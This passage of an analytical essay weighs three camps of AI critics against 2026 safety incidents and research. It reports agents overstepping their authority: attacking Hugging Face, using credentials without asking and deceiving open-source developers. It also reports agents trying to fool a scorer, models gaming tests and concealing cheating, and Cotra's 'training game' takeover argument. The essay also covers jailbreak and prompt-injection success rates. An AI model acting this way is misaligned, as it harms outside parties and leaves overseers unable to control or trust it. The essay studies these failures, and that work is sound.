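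The effort also varies between companies. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research organization, tested four models under identical conditions to measure what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each defeated for less than $300. Other attacks might still succeed against the first two models, but a safeguard that costs so little to defeat offers little protection against a serious criminal.

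Outsiders can also plant instructions in the web pages and emails that an agent reads, hoping the agent will follow them. In OpenAI's automated tests, the rate at which models failed to resist such instructions fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent with Astra. In an outside test by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 selected attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

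Most people who use ChatGPT get a less robust model. In October 2026 OpenAI gave paying customers GPT-6 Sol and other users GPT-6 Luna. Sol scored 97.13 percent and Luna 95.80 percent on resisting planted instructions, according to Bao Yilong's article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, which drew on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). If Astra took the same test, Luna failed about 20 times as often as Astra.

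A failure rate of 0.21 percent would be excellent against a single attempt, but attackers can try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, LeCun's formula for compounding errors applies to them too. An attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts at a failure rate of 3.77 percent, and in 330 attempts at 0.21 percent. That is a big improvement, but a program can easily make 330 attempts. An attacker who plants instructions on a popular web page doesn't have to repeat the attack. If agents read the page a million times, the attack will succeed about 2,100 times at the lower rate.

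Real attack attempts are not independent. Some attacks fail no matter how often someone repeats them, while others may work nearly every time until the developer notices. Repeated attempts also attract attention, and a company can suspend the account or make its model more cautious with that user, as OpenAI does with people it flags as high-risk. These defenses only work when the model runs on the company's own servers.

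Marcus predicted that bad actors would copy much of GPT-4 and leave out the guardrails. They have hardly needed to, because companies release capable models that anyone can download and retrain. The AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Davies found open models 15 times easier to compromise. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that copying is also a risk, because someone can train a new model on a leading model's output and get many of its abilities without its safeguards. Marcus was right about the outcome, though he gave no date and did not foresee how much legitimate companies would contribute to it.

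The industry now treats jailbreaks much as software companies treat security flaws, ranking and repairing them. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, proposed grading each jailbreak by how much harm it makes possible and how easy it is to find and use. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak gets the lowest mark for added capability if it offers an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide. This approach is sensible because nobody expects to eliminate jailbreaks soon.

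### Agents that exceed their authority

All of these attacks involve someone who wants the model to misbehave. In the most serious incidents of 2026, nobody did.

In July, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were working on especially difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic collection of hacking challenges. METR reported the following month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

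The AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident during a cyber test, in which it had given agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI paused its riskiest tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened internet access, had begun monitoring tests as they ran, and was resuming most of its work.

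Smaller violations were common. In July, The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that all five leading models in a set of AISI tests had taken banned shortcuts. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models described the shortcuts as wrong less than half the time.

OpenAI later tested Astra for the same kinds of behavior. In one test, based on the Hugging Face incident, it gave models the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted an easier target nearby that was not part of the task. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol; lower figures are better.

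| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a second model that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Did something seriously out of bounds in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

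OpenAI designed most of these situations to tempt the models, and removed some of the protections that its products have. The coding test was closer to everyday use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and simulated how each model would have continued them. Another model flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one case, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Although Astra did better overall, it searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

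Small failure rates are a problem even without an attacker. At a rate of one serious violation in about 1,600 tasks, a large company that gave its agents a million tasks could expect about 630 to involve something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data or disabling a monitoring system.

These results may also overstate how well Astra behaves, because models behave differently if they suspect a test. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. OpenAI repeated the comparison without those tasks and still found about 57 percent fewer serious violations by Astra than by Sol, which is somewhat reassuring. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of suspicion in about half of its samples when Astra was reasoning at maximum effort. Apollo had only three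 days for its tests, and said that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

AISI's simulated tests were less favorable. It gave Astra imitation hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool, so Astra could not harm anyone. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs it invented identities to deceive the developers of an open-source project and tried to slip malicious code into their software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

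The lower figure shows that clear instructions help a lot. But an employee locked out of a building would not need to be told not to break into the one next door. Astra often asked the user for permission, yet it sometimes went ahead after only automated replies. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. The results would be less worrying if Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognized a simulation. But AISI noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

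In late September The Next Web reported another AISI result. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better at staying within its authority. The gap may partly reflect a difference in skill, since Sol may have attempted attacks and failed more often.

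The same month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company also paused training of its most capable systems for a time, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and said it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

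### Whether the critics foresaw the incidents

Marcus's phrase "reckless and hard to control" describes the Hugging Face incident fairly well. He also forecast that alignment would remain unsolved, and OpenAI's decision to withhold a finished model because it failed to stay within its authority strongly supports that forecast. Judged only by their wording, both forecasts have held for nearly four years.

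The reasons behind these predictions fit much less well. Marcus expected "shake-your-head stupid errors" from a system that did not understand the world. He also expected that engineers could not reliably connect GPT-4 to other software, but the attack on Hugging Face was possible because models had become good at working with other software. The agents pursued a goal competently, by means their operators had not authorized. A hospital that had prepared for the errors Marcus expected would have checked its chatbot's medical advice, but might not have restricted the chatbot's network access.

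LeCun's claim that auto-regressive models are "not controllable" has a similar record. He was wrong if he meant that developers can't reliably get such models to do ordinary work. If he meant that nobody can guarantee what the models won't do, he was right, but that claim is nearly impossible to refute. His explanation that errors accumulate suggests an agent that loses its way, rather than hundreds of agents that keep up an attack. He deserves some credit for insisting that systems should obey fixed safety objectives while they plan, since agents like these would have benefited from them. Nobody has yet shown that his proposed systems would obey such objectives any better.

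The AI-ethics critics' argument about responsibility applies directly to autonomous agents, though they made no forecast about them. Bender and colleagues wanted the organization that deploys a model to be accountable for its output, and Birhane and Raji blamed dangerous failures on builders' choices. In each of these incidents, people chose to test hacking skills, and in AISI's case they deliberately connected the agents to the internet. AISI's remedies, less access and closer supervision, were also human choices.

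Such agents barely existed when these critics wrote, so it would be unfair to fault any of them for not describing them. Counting the incidents as proof of the critics' theories would also be misleading, because the alignment pessimists were the ones who had long warned about capable systems exceeding their instructions.

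## How do the critics' explanations differ from those of alignment pessimists?

Alignment pessimists think a capable model can understand what people want and still pursue something else, because training selects whatever behavior scores well. Deep-learning skeptics blame failures on the models' lack of understanding, and AI-ethics critics blame the choices of the companies that build the models. The pessimists predicted months before ChatGPT came out that ordinary training would make chatbots polite, so the fall in toxic output doesn't count against them as it does against LeCun.

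### Rewarding what looks good

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument in detail in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagined a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and other data, then to imitate people. Magma then rewards it for results that people approve of or that a program scores highly. Companies were already training models in roughly this way, though on easier tasks.

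A model that can do research has to be good at planning. Cotra expected such a model to also understand its own situation, including that people grade its work and that these people make mistakes. She thought its training would contain so many clues that "I am a machine learning model" would be about as obvious to it as the fact that dropped objects fall.

Alex can then earn reward by exploiting its graders' mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, and Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably have earned more reward by lying about it. Today's graders have blind spots too. Suppose honesty earns the most reward on 990 of 1,000 training tasks and deception earns the most on the other 10. An opportunist that deceives only on those 10 will outscore a model that is always honest, so training favors the opportunist. Cotra called this strategy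 "playing the training game". The opportunist keeps a small advantage if Magma corrects nine of the ten tasks, and ties with the honest model if Magma corrects all ten.

Better supervision therefore changes how the opportunist behaves but doesn't remove it. If Magma hires more thoughtful graders, Alex gains by learning what they miss. Punishing a failed attempt to seize control may only teach Alex to wait for a better chance. Once many copies of Alex are doing research faster than people can follow, graders can judge only broad results, such as profits. Cotra argued that Alex would then do better by taking control of its own rewards than by continuing to please anyone. Taking control would also help Alex if it had come to want something other than reward.

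She concluded that a takeover was more likely than not if this kind of training kept working on harder tasks and companies both raced ahead and took only basic precautions. She did not claim that companies would do either, and she called the exact scenario very unlikely.

The most doubtful step is the assumption that training will find the highest-scoring strategy. It doesn't always, and a general habit of honesty may be easier to learn than a policy that depends on predicting when graders will be wrong. Cotra considered arguments of this kind but thought it dangerous to bet that training powerful enough to produce Alex would overlook a strategy that reliably scores higher. Her reply is good if deception often raises the score, but weaker if it does so only once in a million tasks, because the deceptive strategy then has only a tiny advantage.

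### Why skill might spread further than good behavior

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a related argument that doesn't require a model to care about reward. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argued that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behavior will. His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on their genes, and gave them hunger and sexual desire because these usually had that result. When people became clever enough to understand genes, they invented condoms instead of trying to make as many copies of their genes as possible.

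*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of this debate, notes that the claim also appears in AGI Ruin, a list of dangers by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. His reason was that the world corrects false beliefs but not aims. For example, a delivery robot that earns a reward whenever a customer presses a button marked "satisfied" might learn to aim at delivering parcels or at getting the button pressed. If its map is wrong, it fails with either aim, so training improves the map. But as long as delivering the parcel is the only way to get the button pressed, both aims produce the same behavior, and training can't distinguish them. The behavior differs only once the robot can press the button itself.

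One commenter on Soares's post challenged the evolutionary analogy, pointing out that the human example can't show which alignment plans will fail unless someone works out how training an AI differs from evolution. Soares accepted that people have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee problems and adjust the training. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also presents the opposite case, that good behavior generalizes further than ability. It traces part of the disagreement to how much supervision each side expects AI to have, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

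Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky thought aligning AI was impossible. Soares compared it to mastering an ordinary scientific field. Yudkowsky thought researchers could solve it within a century if they could retry after every failure, but he expected the first serious failure of a sufficiently capable system to kill everyone.

### What the pessimists said about politeness

Cotra expected companies' existing methods to eliminate the "great majority" of problems unrelated to takeover, such as prejudiced speech, encouraging addiction, extremism or self-harm, and erratic acts such as deleting an entire codebase. She worried that a company would see these improvements and conclude that the model was safe to release.

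Soares described an imaginary company that trains a system to answer moral questions correctly, finds this no harder than training it to answer other questions, and concludes that it got lucky. He expected models to improve on various measures of alignment and to create "a false sense of security". Yudkowsky compared training a powerful system to accept being shut down with training a calculator to say that 222 + 222 = 555. He thought developers might get the wrong sum reliably in training, but that the error would probably not persist when the calculator was given new kinds of arithmetic problems.

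Cotra's forecast about prejudiced speech fits what happened with open abuse in ordinary use, but not with covert bias. Her forecast also looks optimistic about serious mistakes, since coding agents still delete things they shouldn't. But she was writing about a far more capable model than any that existed in 2022, so today's chatbots don't test her forecast directly.

Politeness doesn't support the pessimists' larger claim either. If they expected chatbots to become polite whether or not later systems would be dangerous, then politeness is not evidence about the danger. Soares raised this objection himself, asking whether his view was unfalsifiable. He replied that he was stating in advance which evidence he would not count against it, and admitted that doubters were likely to remain unconvinced until it was too late. He said a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.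 His answer is more candid than most of the critics' forecasts, but it gives an undecided reader little to check.

### Three explanations side by side

| | Deep-learning skeptics | AI-ethics critics | Alignment pessimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model lack? | A model of the world and the ability to plan | Representative data, meaning behind its words, and a maker who answers for them | Aims that match its makers' intentions |
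| What happens to failures as capability grows? | They persist until someone changes the architecture | They become harder to notice and reach more people | Everyday failures fade, and the rest become more dangerous |
| What is a typical failure? | An invented court case | A stereotype, or bad medical advice in a confident tone | An agent that states a rule and then breaks it |
| What is the remedy? | World models, explicit reasoning and built-in safety objectives | Documented data, suitable uses and legal liability | Ways to control a system's aims before it is too capable to correct |
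| What does a polite chatbot prove? | That developers patched some known failures | That the most visible harm fell, though bias may remain | Very little, since a dangerous model would also be polite |

Both camps agree that a person's approval of an answer is poor evidence that it is correct or well-intentioned. Bender complained that Google's contractors judged whether answers looked plausible without checking them. Cotra started from the same weakness and asked what a model would do if it understood the people rating its answers. LeCun's phrase "mitigated but not fixed" also fairly describes Cotra's view of human feedback.

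The critics and the pessimists disagree sharply about which dangers deserve attention. In March 2023, the *Stochastic Parrots* team criticized an open letter calling for a pause in AI development for focusing on hypothetical risks and neglecting people whom AI systems were already harming.

### Too stupid or too capable

Marcus was afraid for a different reason than the alignment pessimists. In the spring of 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot falsely accused a lawyer of sexual harassment because it misread an op-ed that reported the opposite. "I am not afraid because GPT is too smart," Marcus wrote in *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance*, "I am afraid because GPT is too stupid". He thought a model that can't check facts could do great harm if enough people used it. He also called language models "very difficult to steer", and any pessimist would have agreed with him about that.

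In the same essay, Marcus criticized Yudkowsky for being impressed by an anecdote about GPT-4. Marcus said that if GPT-4 really understood its instructions "in a repeatable and robust way", he would have to reconsider many of his beliefs. GPT-4 probably didn't meet that condition, but the models of late 2026 follow long, complicated instructions well enough to work in other software for hours, so Marcus has more reason to reconsider now.

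LeCun thinks that language models are uncontrollable but too limited to be a grave threat. He wrote in 2024 that before anyone urgently worked out how to control AI much smarter than people, researchers needed the beginnings of a design for something smarter than a house cat. He does take the safety of future systems seriously. The planning systems he proposes would predict the result of each possible plan and pick the one with the lowest total of

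task cost + guardrail cost

The task cost measures how far the predicted result is from what the user asked for, and the guardrail cost measures how badly it breaks a safety rule. Suppose a household robot is fetching a kettle. The direct route has a task cost of 2 but passes close to a toddler, so its guardrail cost is 50. A detour has a task cost of 5 and a guardrail cost of 0, so the robot takes the detour. The robot applies the safety rule to every plan, so it doesn't need someone to have graded a similar case during training, which would be a real advantage over fine-tuning.

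But the robot has to recognize a toddler, and somebody has to turn "don't endanger people" into a number. If engineers train those parts on examples, many of the problems of fine-tuning return. Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to make an objective refer to things in the world rather than to a system's readings of them. A robot could avoid a high guardrail penalty by blocking its camera, which would satisfy its objective but still endanger the toddler. The pessimists might well find LeCun's system more worrying than a chatbot, because it would search systematically for the plan that scores best under rules that people may have written badly.

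LeCun expects engineers to improve the guardrails through trial and error, as they did with jet engines. This is probably his main disagreement with the pessimists, who accept that this method works for machines whose failures people survive, but don't expect people to survive the most important AI failure.

### What an invented citation can show

An invented court case is evidence for the skeptics only if the chatbot can't distinguish real cases from its own guesses. A tester could check this by asking a chatbot for citations, then asking in new conversations how likely each case is to be real. If the chatbot gives the invented cases low odds, it had enough information to abstain, and its training or instructions led it to answer anyway.

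Recent results suggest that models often do have such information. The GPT-4 base model was already well calibrated, and Gemini 4 Carbon now declines most of the hard questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues argued that earlier models guessed because tests rewarded it. If so, the guessing was a mild case of the mechanism Cotra described, in which a model does what scores well instead of what its users want, but it didn't involve plotting against them.

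The skeptics' explanation still fits some errors better. A model that has learned a popular myth may state it confidently, and changing the reward for abstaining would not help.

### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

It is harder to blame ignorance when an agent states a rule and then breaks it. The best evidence about such behavior comes from July's attack on Hugging Face. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Cotra made the 2022 argument, so she had a stake in how people interpreted the incident.

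Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the "flag", the piece of data that counts as proof of success. But they believed a second model would read their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 hoped to learn about the scoring program or get access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. About 60 of them seem to have joined mainly to find out about the scorer.

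The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had no model checking how they got the flag, and they could have received full marks by submitting the one they had. So the incident was partly a failure of knowledge, and many agents might have stopped earlier if they had known this. But their mistake doesn't explain why they were willing to attack another company.

The agents' reasoning shows they often recognized the boundary. One wrote that the user had authorized only "target server, not HF infra" ("HF infra" means Hugging Face's computers). Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back. One refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another, working from a hacked computer, vetoed a plan to email a researcher because that would be social engineering. Across all the records, the investigators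 found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none in which it tried to.

This fits the pessimists' general expectation that an agent can know what its operators want and do something else. It fits Cotra's story about Alex less well:

- The agents seldom reasoned about deceiving people. At least a fifth showed interest in falsifying their records, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, they wanted to trick the automatic scorer.
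- They made little effort to hide their reasoning, which a scorer with full access could also have read.
- Some risked their own tasks for the group. One with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early so that the others could learn about the scorer, and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." A model that cared only about its own reward would do this only if it thought it had already lost, as this agent partly did.

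The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI models, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models taking the hacking test. They did not closely check the counts of motives. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behavior, which would be the most useful information for choosing between the explanations.

### A swarm or a product

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took a more alarmed view of the same events. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) called them "a wakeup call" because the agents had formed a culture of cooperation that let them act as a swarm, change their own goals and sacrifice themselves. The investigators' account supports his claims about cooperation and sacrifice, but gives less support to his claim that the agents changed their goals. Most of them still seem to have wanted a passing score, though some also came to value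 helping the others for its own sake.

In *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate*, Breunig (2026) objected that press coverage exaggerated the models' agency and hid the people who trained and tested them. AI companies deliberately train models to keep going, reason and work together, and those abilities also make them good hackers. Birhane and Raji had argued much the same about ChatGPT.

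Breunig's point is a useful corrective, but it doesn't contradict the pessimists. If a company rewards agents for finishing difficult tasks and seldom rewards them for stopping, it will probably get agents that override their own objections. The company would be responsible for that, and its training would also have selected for behavior it didn't want.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Afterward, about 20 percent of the model's answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were harmful or malicious. It said, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked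 for insecure code for a computer security class.

The skeptics' theory doesn't predict this result. The model still had its knowledge of the world, and it distinguished sabotage from a teaching exercise. The result also shows how fragile good behavior can be, as Soares expected. But the model openly expressed hostility when asked, which a model hiding its hostility until it had an opportunity to act would not do. It seems to have learned to play the kind of character who would give people bad code without warning them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found internal patterns that support this explanation and reported that a few hundred good examples could restore the model's behavior.

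An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to what the pessimists described. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real training tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chat, but not when it worked as an agent. This is good evidence that a model that behaves well in chat can still misbehave as an agent.

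The researchers had made it easier than normal for the model to discover how to cheat, and they also found remedies. One was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but it did not develop the other bad behavior. If a change of wording can prevent the problem, it is not nearly as hard to solve as Yudkowsky expected, at least in models of this ability.

### Models that recognize tests

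Cotra predicted that if the fictional company Magma tested its model Alex in situations designed to tempt it, Alex would gain by estimating how likely it was that it was in one. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found something similar in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained o3 to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the team found evidence that this suspicion itself reduced its misbehavior. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real work.

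A system that failed to understand its surroundings would not recognize a test. But recognizing a test isn't the same as planning to misbehave afterward. Test scenarios are often contrived, and a model may have learned from people's writing that an obvious ethical dilemma calls for a careful answer. Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behavior either, as GPT-6 Astra's attacks in AISI's simulated hacking challenges suggest. It would be odd for a model hiding bad aims to misbehave when it suspected it was being watched, but natural for one that thought it was playing a game.

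### Goals, imitation or poor generalization

All of this behavior may have explanations that don't involve lasting goals. The Hugging Face agents had learned from human text, which includes a lot about hackers, teams and heroic sacrifice. One asked another to accept "permadeath", a term from video games. An agent that finds a message board full of hackers may continue in the same style, much as a base model continues a toxic sentence with more toxicity. More than 90 percent of the agents that had been on the board for some hours joined the attack, as one would expect if they were copying one another.

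Poor generalization is also a plausible explanation. If nearly all training tasks are solvable, a model learns that giving up is a mistake, and it may apply that lesson to an impossible task where stopping is the only acceptable choice.

A pessimist can answer that this explanation would have made little difference to Hugging Face, because an agent that imitates a determined attacker for several days does much the same damage as one that wants to attack. Cotra also allowed that a model might end up with motives other than reward, so her argument doesn't depend on what an agent "really" wants.

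The distinction matters more for the remedy. If the agents were copying each other, keeping them apart should help a great deal. If they had never learned when to stop, developers could include impossible tasks in training and reward agents for reporting them. But if a model is playing the training game, that training will mostly teach it to recognize the impossible tasks that developers plant. Astra's results don't settle the question, because either poor generalization or test recognition could explain why it resisted temptation in OpenAI's imitation of the incident but not always in AISI's simulations. To separate the two explanations, testers would need impossible tasks that a model can't distinguish from its ordinary work, and these become harder to build as models get better at noticing tests.
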